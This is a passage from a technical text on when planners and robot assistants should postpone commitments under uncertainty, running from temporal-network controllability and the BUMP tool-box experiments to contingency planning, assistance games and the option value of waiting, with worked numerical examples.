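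In the oven example, $\omega_1$ could be the quick dough and $\omega_2$ the slow one. Both histories are empty until hour 2, so a dynamic strategy that switches on the oven at hour 1.2 for the quick dough must do the same for the slow dough.

*Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) shows that weak controllability is the hardest kind of controllability to check, even though it is the weakest of the three properties. With $n$ time points and $m$ constraints, checking strong controllability takes time proportional to at most $mn$, and dynamic controllability to at most $n^3$. Weak controllability is coNP-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Checking a single combination of durations is easy, since it leaves an ordinary temporal network, but ruling out failure may require checking a very large number of combinations. This difficulty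 matters less for practical scheduling, because weak controllability is of little use to anyone who can't learn the durations in advance.

### Does waiting for information pay?

In *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags*, Van den Houten, Planken and colleagues (2024) tested whether schedules that react to observed durations do better than the alternatives. They were motivated by biomanufacturing, where cooling might have to start 10 to 30 minutes after fermentation starts. Maximum delays like this make late tasks risky. If another task is slow to release the cooling equipment, the scheduler cannot push everything back, because the fermentation is already running.

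Their dynamic method combines several of the techniques above. It first solves for fixed times, assuming every task takes its maximum time, and applies chaining to get a partial-order schedule. It then replaces the fixed durations with contingent links and tests the network for dynamic controllability. The method stops if the network fails the test. Otherwise, an execution algorithm starts each task as early as the network allows, given the tasks that have finished so far.

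They compared this with fixed schedules that allowed for long durations, and with a method that recomputed the rest of the schedule whenever a task ended at an unexpected time. The problems had between 10 and 100 tasks. A task with a nominal duration of 9 took between 6 and 12 in the low-noise condition, and between 3 and 15 in the high-noise condition. The table shows the share of runs in which each method met all the constraints, leaving out runs that would have been impossible even with perfect foresight. The fixed schedules in the table allow for durations at the 90th percentile.

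| Tasks | Noise | Dynamic | Fixed schedule | Rescheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Low | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| 100 | Low | 84% | 91% | 88% |
| 10 | High | 63% | 64% | 63% |
| 100 | High | 79% | 36% | 33% |

With low noise, the dynamic method failed most often. It requires a schedule that works for every combination of durations, so it rejects in advance problems where bad combinations are possible but unlikely. A fixed schedule usually succeeds on these problems. With high noise and many tasks, bad combinations become common, so the dynamic method's guarantee is much more valuable. Rescheduling did no better than a fixed schedule here, even though it used the same observations as the dynamic method. Each time, it planned for a single estimate of the remaining durations, so it could start a task that left no way to cope with a later delay.

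When the dynamic method succeeded, its projects usually finished sooner. On problems with 50 tasks and low noise, its schedules were about 3% shorter than the other method's in runs where both succeeded. It also needed much less computing time during execution than rescheduling did.

The test can reject a problem that has a solution, because it examines only the partial-order schedule derived from one fixed schedule. Van den Houten and colleagues found that building this fixed schedule from the longest possible durations produced far more controllable networks than using shorter ones. As with all loosening, a poor early commitment can remove flexibility needed later.

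Waiting also can't make up for a deadline that is too tight. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) contains a proof of how much extra time a set of manufacturing jobs needs if each job is a series of tasks with uncertain durations. For each job, the scheduler takes the difference between the longest and the shortest duration of every task and adds these up. The largest total among the jobs is

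$$\Delta^* = \max_j \sum_{t \in T_j} (\overline{d}_t - \underline{d}_t)$$

where $T_j$ is the set of tasks in job $j$, and $\underline{d}_t$ and $\overline{d}_t$ are the shortest and longest durations of task $t$. If each job's deadline is its shortest total duration plus $\Delta^*$, the network is dynamically controllable. With any smaller allowance, it is not.

Suppose the only job consists of A, which takes 3 to 4 hours, and B, which takes 2 to 3. The shortest total is 5 hours and the allowance is 2, so the deadline has to be hour 7 or later. With a deadline of hour 6, the job is late whenever both tasks take their longest. It would be clear at hour 4 that A had run long, but B could still take 3 hours no matter when it started.

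## Postponing a decision until a sensor supplies the fact

A scheduler can check before work starts that a schedule is dynamically controllable, meaning that the scheduler can cope with every duration it might observe. A planner that lacks a fact often can't complete its plan in advance. The robot with the bolt under the sink, for example, can't choose a wrench until it has gone there and measured the bolt. One solution is to start carrying out the plan before it is complete. The robot's first actions can then interfere with the part it hasn't planned yet, a risk that deferral did not carry in POP or MOLGEN.

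### Defer or default

BUMP, a planner that Duane Olawsky and Maria Gini described in 1990, can defer a goal that depends on an unknown fact. It adds a sensor operation to the plan, along with any steps the sensor requires, and plans the rest of the goal after the robot has taken the reading. Alternatively, BUMP can assume a default value and plan as if that value were known.

Krebsbach, Olawsky and Gini, in *Sensing and Deferral in Planning*, tested both options in a simulated room with three open tool boxes, S, T and U. The robot must close each box and bolt it shut with a particular bolt, which starts inside that box. Each bolt needs a wrench of matching size. The robot knows where all the bolts and wrenches are and can carry any number of them in its tool belt, but it may have to measure a bolt to learn its size.

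BUMP also needs a rule for when to stop planning and let the robot act, and Krebsbach and colleagues compared two. Under Stop and Execute, the robot starts as soon as BUMP reaches a goal that depends on a reading it has planned to take. The robot carries out the sensor operation and everything ordered before it, and then BUMP resumes planning. Under Continue Elsewhere, BUMP sets that goal aside and works on the others, much as MOLGEN suspended a step that had too little information. The robot starts only when BUMP has planned or deferred every goal, and the robot stops after each reading so that BUMP can finish planning for a deferred goal.

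### Premature action

Suppose BUMP has the bolt sizes for S and T but not for U, and plans for the goals in the order S, T, U. The wrench that fits U's bolt is in S. After planning for the first two goals, BUMP sends the robot to measure U's bolt. If the robot bolts S shut on the way, BUMP gets the measurement only after the wrench it needs is shut inside. Bolting S was a premature action, which is an executed action that the robot later has to undo because it interferes with a goal BUMP had not yet planned for.

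POP would have detected this conflict. A complete plan would include taking the wrench out of S, with a causal link protecting the condition that S is open. Bolting S would threaten that link, and promotion would move the bolting later. BUMP had no such link because it did not yet have the information about which wrench the robot would need. Its mistake is also harder to undo than a wrong choice during POP's search, because undoing it requires physically unbolting a box.

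Each of the three wrenches could start in any of the three boxes, which gives 27 placements. Krebsbach and colleagues combined these with the six goal orders and the eight patterns of known and unknown bolt sizes to get 1,296 cases for each strategy. They counted a run as a success only if the robot never had to undo a premature action. In separate runs, they let the robot undo and redo such actions and counted all the actions it took. The table gives the results for Stop and Execute.

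| Unknown bolt sizes | Success, average over goal orders | Success, best goal order | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20.5 |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 23.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 63% | 27.2 |
| 3 | 37% | 37% | 30.8 |

These rates would probably be higher in most other settings. Krebsbach and colleagues deliberately chose hard problems, and put each bolt in its own box so that the robot would have less reason to visit the other boxes early. But they assumed the sensor was always right.

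A simple count shows why the robot fails so often with three unknowns. Suppose it measures one bolt, fetches the wrench and bolts that box before measuring the next bolt. The first wrench can be in any of the three boxes, because all of them are open. The second has to be in one of the two boxes still open, and the third in the last one. The robot can therefore succeed in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of the 27 placements, or 22%. Stop and Execute did better, succeeding in 37% of cases, but Continue Elsewhere succeeded in only 22%.

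With one unknown, Continue Elsewhere performed better than Stop and Execute because planning further ahead let it detect conflicts and reorder actions before the robot moved. With two unknowns it was usually worse, and with three it was much worse. Krebsbach and colleagues explain that the extra planning became less informed as the number of unknowns grew, so BUMP's ordering decisions became more arbitrary. Continue Elsewhere postponed acting but kept making commitments, which the robot then carried out. FLECS had a similar problem with its eight brushes when it postponed the painting but chose the brushes immediately.

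### Taking the unknowns first

The order of the goals strongly affected success. With one unknown, Stop and Execute succeeded in all 27 placements if BUMP took the goal with the unknown bolt first, but in only 17 if it took that goal second or third. With two unknowns, Stop and Execute succeeded in 63% of placements when either uncertain goal came first and in 37% when the known one did. The first measurement does no harm because the robot makes it while every box is still open.

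Krebsbach and colleagues therefore advise taking goals with unknowns first, so that most of the sensing happens early. The robot then starts acting before BUMP has planned much, which could itself lead to premature actions. In most cases, however, it mattered more that BUMP could plan the remaining goals with better information.

The advice is slightly different when the aim is to reduce the number of actions. BUMP should then put one uncertain goal first and, if possible, another last. With two uncertain goals, this order took 26.1 actions on average, compared with 26.4 when both uncertain goals came first and 29.1 when the known goal did. Most of the benefit comes from starting with an uncertain goal.

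To follow this advice, a planner has to know which goals depend on which unknown facts. That was easy here because each goal had its own bolt. It would be harder in a kitchen, where not knowing whether the oven works could affect half the goals.

Krebsbach and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, Sense Before Closing, under which the robot takes all its readings before it closes any box. This keeps it from shutting away a wrench that it later turns out to need. The robot avoids the work of unbolting boxes but may have to visit every box twice, and the extra travel is worthwhile only if the boxes are close together.

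The Sense Before Closing rule postpones actions that take options away, even when BUMP already has all the information it needs to plan them. Even if S's bolt is a known size, BUMP waits because another goal might need something inside. But the rule works only because its designers knew that closing a box was the harmful action, and BUMP had no general way to work that out.

### When a guess beats a perfect sensor

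The success rates can also show when BUMP should assume a bolt size instead of measuring it. Let $q_k$ be the best success rate with $k$ unknowns, using whichever strategy and goal order did best:

$$q_0 = 1, \quad q_1 = 1, \quad q_2 = 0.67, \quad q_3 = 0.37$$

The value for two unknowns comes from Continue Elsewhere, which, with a good goal order, could slightly outperform Stop and Execute. The value for three unknowns comes from Stop and Execute.

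Suppose that none of the three sizes is known and the sensor is perfect. If the robot measures all three bolts, it succeeds with probability 0.37. If BUMP assumes a default for one bolt, it plans as if there were only two unknowns, but the plan fails if the default is wrong. With a default that is right with probability $r$, guessing is better when

$$r \times 0.67 > 0.37, \quad \text{or about} \quad r > 0.55$$

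A default that is right 55% of the time is therefore as good as a sensor that is always right. If the sensor is right only 80% of the time, the default needs to be right only 44% of the time to match it.

With better defaults, guessing more than once can raise the success rate. Suppose each default is right 90% of the time and the sensor is perfect. One guess gives a success rate of 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.60, two give 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, and three give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. The best plan is to guess two sizes and measure the third bolt at the start. Guessing the third size too would not help, because BUMP can already handle a single unknown without any premature actions.

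The case for guessing is weaker than it first appears. At the 55% threshold, the robot fails almost two-thirds of the time whether it guesses or measures. The perfect sensor does badly only because its readings arrive after the robot has closed some of the boxes. Under Sense Before Closing, the readings would arrive in time, and guessing could not succeed more often than using a perfect sensor. Guessing is attractive mainly when early sensing would take too many trips. The calculation also counts every failure as equally bad, though after a wrong guess the robot may only have to fetch another wrench.

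If the robot can recover from mistakes, Krebsbach and colleagues suggest comparing expected costs instead. One strategy is to try the default, use the sensor if the default fails, and ask a person to intervene if the reading is wrong too. If the sensor is right with probability $s$, the expected cost is

$$r\,C(D) + (1-r)\,s\,C(DS) + (1-r)(1-s)\,C(DSI)$$

where $C(DS)$, for example, is the total cost when the default fails and the sensor succeeds. For one unknown, there are only five such strategies to compare. For $n$ unknowns, computing the expected cost of just one scenario takes time proportional to $n3^n$, and a planner would have to compare many scenarios. Krebsbach and colleagues concluded that planners need rules of thumb for this choice.

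### A branch for every observation

A contingency planner prepares a branch for each possible observation before the robot moves, so the robot does not have to act on an unfinished plan. Mark Peot and David Smith's CNLP (1992) extended partial-order planning in this way, and several other planners followed.

Pryor and Collins, in *Planning for Contingencies*, illustrate the planner Cassandra with a driver going to Evanston. Western Avenue is quicker if traffic is light, while Ashland Avenue is slower but always usable. Cassandra's plan is to drive to Western, check the traffic, decide which route to take, and follow the branch for that route. The decision is a step in the plan, and its precondition is that the driver knows whether the traffic is bad. Cassandra puts this precondition on its agenda like any other and adds the traffic check to satisfy it.

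Cassandra's plan specifies when the driver will decide, what the driver will need to know by then, and how to find it out, whereas a POP plan doesn't specify when to settle an open ordering. Pryor and Collins describe contingency plans as plans that defer some decisions until the relevant information is available.

C-BURIDAN adds probabilities and unreliable sensors. *Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution*, by Draper, Hanks and Weld, explains it with the example of a factory robot that has to paint a widget, process it and notify a supervisor. Processing means shipping the widget if it is sound and rejecting it if it is flawed. The widget has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the robot can't observe this directly. However, flawed widgets initially have a visible blemish and sound ones don't. An inspection detects a blemish 90% of the time and never reports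 one that isn't there.

A planner that can't use the inspection does best to ship the widget, which is right 70% of the time. C-BURIDAN's plan can include both shipping and rejecting, but each action threatens the other because each works only on a widget that the robot has not processed yet. Demotion or promotion could remove only one of the two threats. C-BURIDAN can remove both by branching. It adds the inspection and makes the robot ship the widget only after a good report and reject it only after a bad one, so the two actions never occur in the same run. The robot then makes the wrong choice only if the widget is flawed and the inspection misses the blemish, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Painting fails 5% of the time, so the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215.

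The robot also has to inspect the widget before painting it, because paint covers the blemish but leaves the flaw. If the robot painted first, it could still ship or reject the widget, but it would have destroyed the evidence it needed to choose between them. C-BURIDAN detects this as an ordinary threat. The inspection relies on the original link between blemishes and flaws, which painting would break, so the planner puts painting after the inspection. Painting first would be premature because it removes information, whereas BUMP's premature actions removed options.

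Sensing can have side effects. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 2013), first published in 1994, includes a sensor that detects blemishes by taking a flash photograph. The sensor needs a charged battery, and taking the photograph drains the battery and lights up the room. A planner has to weigh these effects against the value of the reading, since a later step might need the battery.

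Planning every branch in advance can make plans large and slow to produce. Cassandra's plan for opening a safe with an unknown combination has a branch for every possible combination. If the money in the safe is for a restaurant and a film, the plan repeats the entire evening in every branch, because Cassandra can't merge branches after the safe is open. C-BURIDAN can merge branches, so its widget plan needs only one step for notifying the supervisor. In the tool-box room, three unknown bolts with ten possible sizes each would give 1,000 combinations of readings. Pryor and Collins believed that Cassandra's running time was exponential, though they had not analysed it, and the program was too slow for anything but simple problems.

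Sometimes a planner can avoid branching because the same actions work in every case. Pryor and Collins discuss a well-known puzzle in which a bomb is in one of two identical packages, and dunking the right package in a toilet disarms it. No sensor can distinguish the packages, but the robot can dunk both. An extended version of Cassandra finds this plan by checking that the actions for one case do no harm in the other.

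### Assuming a state and replanning

Later planners often went back to planning during execution. In *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, Brafman and Shani (2014) point out that a full tree of branches can grow exponentially, making it impossible to build for even moderately complex problems. Their planner, SDR, picks one of the states the world might be in and makes a single plan, assuming that all observations will match that state. When an observation contradicts the assumption, SDR rules out every state that does not fit the observation, picks another and plans again.

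This resembles BUMP's defaults, but SDR checks its assumption before acting on it. In one of Brafman and Shani's examples, monsters occupy some squares of a grid, and the agent can smell a monster from an adjacent square. SDR may assume that a square is safe when it plans, but the plan must include enough smelling to establish this before the agent enters the square. If the assumption is wrong, SDR replans, whereas BUMP would act on the wrong value.

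SDR can still act too early because it plans for only one of the possible states. Brafman and Shani prove that an idealised version reaches any reachable goal, but only under assumptions about how the problem's states connect. In the tool-box room, a robot can always unbolt a box and continue. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) gives an example where recovery is impossible, since a rover on the Moon cannot restore a damaged hardware connector. In such cases, discovering the true state after the action is too late, so the extra effort of planning for several possible states is easier to justify.

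Robots can also postpone repairing a plan. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) describes a robot that starts with an optimistic plan and revises it as it learns more. If it discovers that a mug won't move, it deletes the steps that involved moving the mug but does not immediately fill the gap they leave. It continues with any steps that are still usable, to avoid planning a repair while conditions are uncertain.

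Planners based on large language models face the same choice between postponing a decision and assuming a default. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared conservative agents, which planned only with observed facts, with aggressive agents, which filled in the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal. In one task, the agent had to find a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. Some aggressive agents received statistics about the layout, such as that one room was to the west of another in 83% of buildings.

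Both kinds of agent solved a similar share of the problems. In the coin task, the conservative agents made far fewer failed attempts. Without the statistics, the aggressive agents' guesses were usually wrong, and they needed almost as many calls to the language model as the conservative ones. With the statistics, they needed about 40% fewer.

Mistakes were much easier to recover from in these tasks than in the tool-box room. When an action turned out to be impossible, the agent received an error message and could plan again from where it was. The similar success rates are therefore weak evidence about tasks in which a wrong guess or an early action does lasting damage.

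Huang and colleagues also found that the models treated the statistics almost as facts. BUMP's calculation would count an 83% reliable default as wrong about one time in six and compare that risk with the effort of looking. The agents in the experiment received only accurate statistics.

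## Postponing choices that depend on an unknown reward

A robot can measure a bolt as soon as it reaches the sink, but it can learn which pie Alice wants only from Alice. To plan for this, the robot needs a model that includes Alice as well as the kitchen.

### The assistance game in full

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define their assistance game as

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

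$S$ is the set of world states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. $\Theta$ is the set of possible wishes, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is both players' reward if the wish is $\theta$. Each $\theta$ defines one candidate reward, a reward function the robot thinks the person may have. $P_0$ is the probability distribution over the first state and $\theta$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Both players know $P_0$, but only the person sees $\theta$, which stays fixed. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action and then see the other's action.

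The robot keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, which is a probability for each wish, and updates it whenever the person acts:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the person's policy. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want apple or cherry, and would put cherries on the counter with probability 0.8 if she wanted cherry and 0.2 if she wanted apple. If the cherries appear, the robot's belief that she wants cherry rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief, so the robot needs to remember nothing else about the past.

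The proof replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule with one action for every possible wish. This reduces the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with one decision-maker and a partly hidden state. However, the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of wishes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the coordinator has $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$ options at each step. If each player has four actions, three wishes give 4³ × 4 = 256 options, and ten wishes give more than four million.

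Exact methods are therefore limited to very small games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes even an exponentially faster version as too slow for a robot to use while it works, and offers an exact solution for games in which one step can settle the robot's uncertainty. For games that the same two players repeat, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient learning methods that guarantee only about 63% of the best achievable reward in the long run. Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool on the podcast AXRP.

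The coordinator also needs a person who follows its rules, and nobody can count on that. Shah describes a simpler reduction on the TalkRL podcast. The robot assumes it knows how Alice would behave for each thing she might want, treats her behaviour as part of how the world changes, and plans alone. This reduction leaves out her reasons to teach the robot, but it is enough to work out which choices the robot should postpone.

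### One plan or two phases

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance with two-phase reward learning. A two-phase learner has two separate modules. The first estimates the reward by interacting with the person, and its estimate can be a probability distribution over several rewards. The second then acts to maximize the expected reward. In an assistance game, a single module does both jobs. The paper shows that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted assistance game in which all communication comes before any other action.

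The restriction rules out the best plan for the pie, because that plan involves asking Alice a question partway through. A two-phase learner has to either guess the filling or wait until she comes home to start the pie.

One proposed fix is to alternate between the modules, perhaps with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting. Shah says that this doesn't work either, and the pie example suggests why. When the crust is ready, the acting module has a probability for each fruit but doesn't account for the possibility of learning more, so it puts in whichever filling looks best instead of waiting for Alice.

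Shah gives two other benefits of planning and learning together. First, the assistant can postpone a question until the answer matters. A household robot that tried to learn Alice's whole reward function first might ask when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, then where she would hide if Martians landed. All three answers are part of her reward function, but recognising that the third will probably never be needed requires a module that predicts what the robot will be doing. Second, the assistant can learn from what the person does during the task. It might begin with the dirty dishes, notice Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, and get out the mixing bowl.

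These arguments are about ideal agents. Shah says the paper is about whether the best possible behaviour in an assistance game is what people would want, not how to achieve it. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) provide some experimental support in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. Their assistant suggests actions to a person who is planning a day trip or managing a shop's stock, and learns the person's reward from their responses. Simulated people earned more reward with this help than when a system first learned their rewards and then took over. Learning during the task may not explain all of this gain, though, because the assistant also left the final decision to the person, who could reject bad advice.

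### Actions that are right under every candidate

The crust is safe to start on because it is the right next step whichever fruit Alice wants. An action $a$ is reward-robust in state $s$ if it is optimal under every candidate reward:

$$Q(s, a; \theta) = \max_{a'} Q(s, a'; \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

$Q(s, a; \theta)$ is the value the action would have if the robot knew that the wish was $\theta$. A choice is reward-dependent if its best option differs between candidate rewards, as with the choice of filling.

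A reward-robust action must be the best available action under every candidate, but it can be worth more under some than others. Alice may care much more about cherry pie than about apple pie, for example, which would make the crust more valuable if she wants cherry. An action that has the highest $Q$ under each wish also has the highest average $Q$, however the robot weights the wishes. The robot can therefore recognise a reward-robust action without knowing how likely each candidate is, provided that its list of candidates is complete.

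Often no action is reward-robust. If the robot must choose between rolling out pastry for Alice's pie and chopping onions for her soup, and she wants only one of the dishes, neither action is best under both candidates. Adding a candidate can remove reward-robust actions but never create one, because an action must then be best under the new candidate as well as all the others.

### Act first or ask first?

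Suppose the robot has a reward-robust action available and can also ask Alice what she wants. Asking takes one step, gives a reward of $-c$ and leaves the kitchen unchanged, and Alice answers fully and truthfully. The robot can ask now or later on the same terms. Let $R(s,a)$ be the action's immediate reward, and let $V$ be the value of everything that follows once the robot has both taken the action and learned what Alice wants.

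If the robot acts first and then asks, it can expect

$$E[R(s,a)] - \gamma c + \gamma^2 E[V]$$

If it asks first, it learns the wish but still takes the same action, since that action is best whatever the answer is. It can then expect

$$-c + \gamma E[R(s,a)] + \gamma^2 E[V]$$

The last terms cancel, so the gain from acting first is

$$(1-\gamma)\,(c + E[R(s,a)])$$

In a small example, Alice wants either an apple pie or a cherry pie, each with probability 0.5. Making the dough takes one step and gives no reward. Asking her which pie she wants gives a reward of −1, the right filling gives 10, and the wrong one gives 2. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

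| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Dough, question, right filling | 0 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 | 7.2 |
| Question, dough, right filling | −1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 | 7.1 |
| Dough, guessed filling | 0 + 0.9 × 6 | 5.4 |

Asking is much better than guessing, but asking after making the dough is only 0.1 better than asking before, which is what the formula gives for $c$ = 1 and $E[R]$ = 0. Both plans finish the pie at the same time, so the only gain from making the dough first is that the penalty for asking comes one step later. If ten steps of work suited either fruit, the robot could ask after all ten, and the gain would rise to 0.65.

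Asking first can even be better under the formula. If making the dough has a cost of 3, the dough-first plan is worth 4.2 and the question-first plan 4.4, because it is now better to incur the small cost of asking first and delay the large cost of the dough. So a reward-robust action is the right choice among the kitchen tasks, but it shouldn't always come before the question.

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), postponing the question gains nothing unless it might become unnecessary in the meantime. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Alice mentions the fruit unprompted while the robot is making the dough. Making the dough first then avoids the penalty for asking one time in five, a gain of 0.2 even without discounting. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the value of the dough-first plan rises from 7.2 to 7.56, because the robot also finishes a step earlier when it doesn't have to ask. Shah's question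 about Martians is an extreme case, since a robot that waits will almost certainly never need to ask it.

The gain is also larger when the robot cannot ask yet, as in Shah's version of the pie example. If Alice comes home after one step, a robot that makes the dough in the meantime still gets 7.2, while one that waits to ask her before making the dough gets 6.39. Most of the benefit of starting early therefore comes from using time when the robot would otherwise be idle.

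If the dough depends on the filling, the robot may do better to ask before making it. Suppose apple and cherry need different doughs, and replacing a wrong one takes an extra step that has a reward of −2. A robot that makes one of the doughs before asking is right half the time and gets 7.2. The other half of the time, it gets −0.9 − 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.77. The average is 5.985, below the 7.1 for asking first. Making the wrong dough is a premature action, like bolting a tool box that the robot has to open again. With these numbers, the robot should make a dough before asking only if it is at least 96% sure that the dough is the right one.

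### Helping while the person's goal is still unclear

Sometimes the person supplies information without being asked. In shared autonomy, a person and an automatic system control a robot together, for example when someone with a disability steers a robotic arm with a joystick. The system has to work out the person's goal from the joystick movements. Most earlier systems began to help only once they could predict one goal with high confidence, which is close to two-phase reward learning.

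Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, measured how much help is lost by waiting for a confident prediction of the user's goal. Their users steered a fork toward one of several bites of food on a plate. When the goal was uncertain, a system that waited took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold, and it provided help only 31% of the time. All the bites were on the same plate, so turning the fork the right way and bringing it near the plate helped with every one, and the new system did this from the start. Users said this early help was the most useful, since it covered the slowest part of the task.

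Whether such an action exists can depend on where the hand is. If it is directly between two objects, any movement toward one is a movement away from the other. If both objects are ahead of it, moving forward helps with either. The system doesn't need to identify these cases separately, because it always chooses the action with the best average value over the possible goals:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q(s, a'; \theta)$$

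If a reward-robust action exists, this rule selects it or an equally good one. Otherwise it selects a compromise, which moves toward a goal as belief in that goal grows.

In user studies, people reached their goals faster and with less joystick input using the new system than using an older one that predicted the goal before helping. They preferred the new system for the feeding task but not clearly for a simpler grasping task. When a person and a robot wrapped gifts together, the new system reduced the person's idle time and collisions between the two, but the results for total time were mixed. Once the older system was confident about the goal, it could use a better motion planner and move faster. The new system could not use some planning techniques because it did not commit to a single goal. A definite state had similarly helped planners that committed early.

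The averaging rule has a serious weakness, because each $Q$ is calculated as if the robot will know the wish from the next step on. Javdani and colleagues accept this because their users keep moving the joystick, which gives the robot information without its having to ask. In the kitchen, Alice may say nothing until the robot asks. When the dough is ready, the rule gives a guessed filling a value of 6, asking 8, and doing nothing 9, because it assumes the answer will arrive even if the robot doesn't ask. The robot would do nothing, make the same calculation at the next step, and never finish the pie.

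### What waiting is worth

Decades earlier, economists studying land use had examined the general reason to postpone such choices. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that uncertainty about the future value of a natural area is a reason to delay irreversible development, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

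Suppose a council can build in a valley now or decide next year. Building now brings 3 this year and 12 afterwards. The untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 20 or nothing, with even odds, and the council will know which by next year. If the council ignores what it will learn, building now is worth 15 and waiting is worth at most 12, because it would build a year later. If it plans to use what it learns, it can keep the valley if the valley is worth 20 and build otherwise. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 12 = 16, so the council should wait.

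The information raises the value of waiting from 12 to 16. This difference of 4 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the council could remove the buildings next year at no cost, it could collect the 3 now and still make the better choice later.

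A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting, because the council also gives up 3 by not building now. Another common measure, named after the economists Dixit and Pindyck, is the net value of preservation when learning is possible (Traeger 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). In the valley it is 16 − 15 = 1.

The filling follows the same pattern. Once the dough is ready, filling the pie at once is worth 6 on average and the right filling is worth 10, so learning Alice's wish is worth 4. Delay reduces the pie's value by 1 and asking the question carries a penalty of 1, so the net gain from waiting is 2. Learning her wish before making the dough is worth nothing, because no answer would change the decision to make it, even though making it uses up the flour for good. An irreversible action is therefore worth postponing only if some possible answer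 would lead the robot to choose a different action, and no answer would do so for a reward-robust action.

Some choices allow partial commitment. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when a decision-maker can choose any level of development rather than only all or none. A robot might likewise fill one small tart per fruit while it waits, if small tarts are cheap enough.

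Promises to others can also close off options. *Planning and Evaluating Multiagent Influences Under Reward Uncertainty* (Witwicki, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies agents that coordinate by committing to affect each other's work in particular ways. An agent that is unsure of the reward may help the group more by making a weaker commitment, because that leaves it more room to change its plans as it learns. If the robot promises someone else the oven from five o'clock, it may have to guess the filling, but promising it from six might leave time to ask Alice.

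### When answers are slow

The case for making the dough before asking depended on an immediate answer. Suppose instead that Alice's answer arrives one step after the robot finishes asking. If the robot asks first, it can make the dough while it waits, and the plan is still worth 7.1. If it makes the dough first, it has nothing useful to do during the wait, and the value falls to 6.39. The robot should therefore ask as early as it can and save the reward-robust work for the wait.

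If the answer would come very slowly, guessing is still better. In this example, a robot that has finished the dough should ask only if it can add the right filling within three steps.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, examined this problem for a robot whose operator is busy with other work. They argue that the robot has to choose the question and what to do while waiting together, because the value of an answer depends on where the robot is when it arrives. For a question $q$ and a policy $\pi$ for the waiting period, they calculate

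$$c(q) + r(s, \pi) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi) \sum_{b'} H_q(b')\, V_{b'}(s')$$

Here $c(q)$ is the penalty for asking the question, written as a negative number, and $r$ is the robot's expected reward while it waits. $T$ is the discounted probability that the robot is in state $s'$ when the answer arrives, $H_q(b')$ is the probability that it has belief $b'$ after the answer, and $V$ is the value of continuing from that state and belief.

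For each possible question, their algorithm treats the last term as a final reward that depends on the robot's state when the answer arrives. It then solves an ordinary planning problem to find the best policy to follow while waiting, and picks the best pair of question and waiting policy. The calculation ignores any questions the robot might ask later. It is also slow when there are many possible answers, because each new belief requires more planning. To reduce this work, Cohn and colleagues group beliefs that imply similar average rewards. They prove that if those averages differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, the values differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times $\varepsilon$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

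### When the person leaves

The value of 7.2 for acting first also depends on Alice still being there to answer. If she leaves while the robot is making the dough, the robot will have to guess. If the chance of this is $p$, the value of acting first falls to 7.2 − 1.8$p$, and asking first is better once $p$ exceeds about 5.6%. The threshold is this low because postponing a question that could be asked now gains so little.

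Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse what a robot should do after the person has gone. In their example, a person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples, and $\theta$ is the weight on paperclips, from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot, working alone, makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. They prove that the robot does best at this stage by acting as if the true reward were the average of the rewards it still considers possible. If it has learned only that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1/3, it uses 1/6. Making 90 staples is then worth 75 and making 50 of each is worth 50, so it makes staples.

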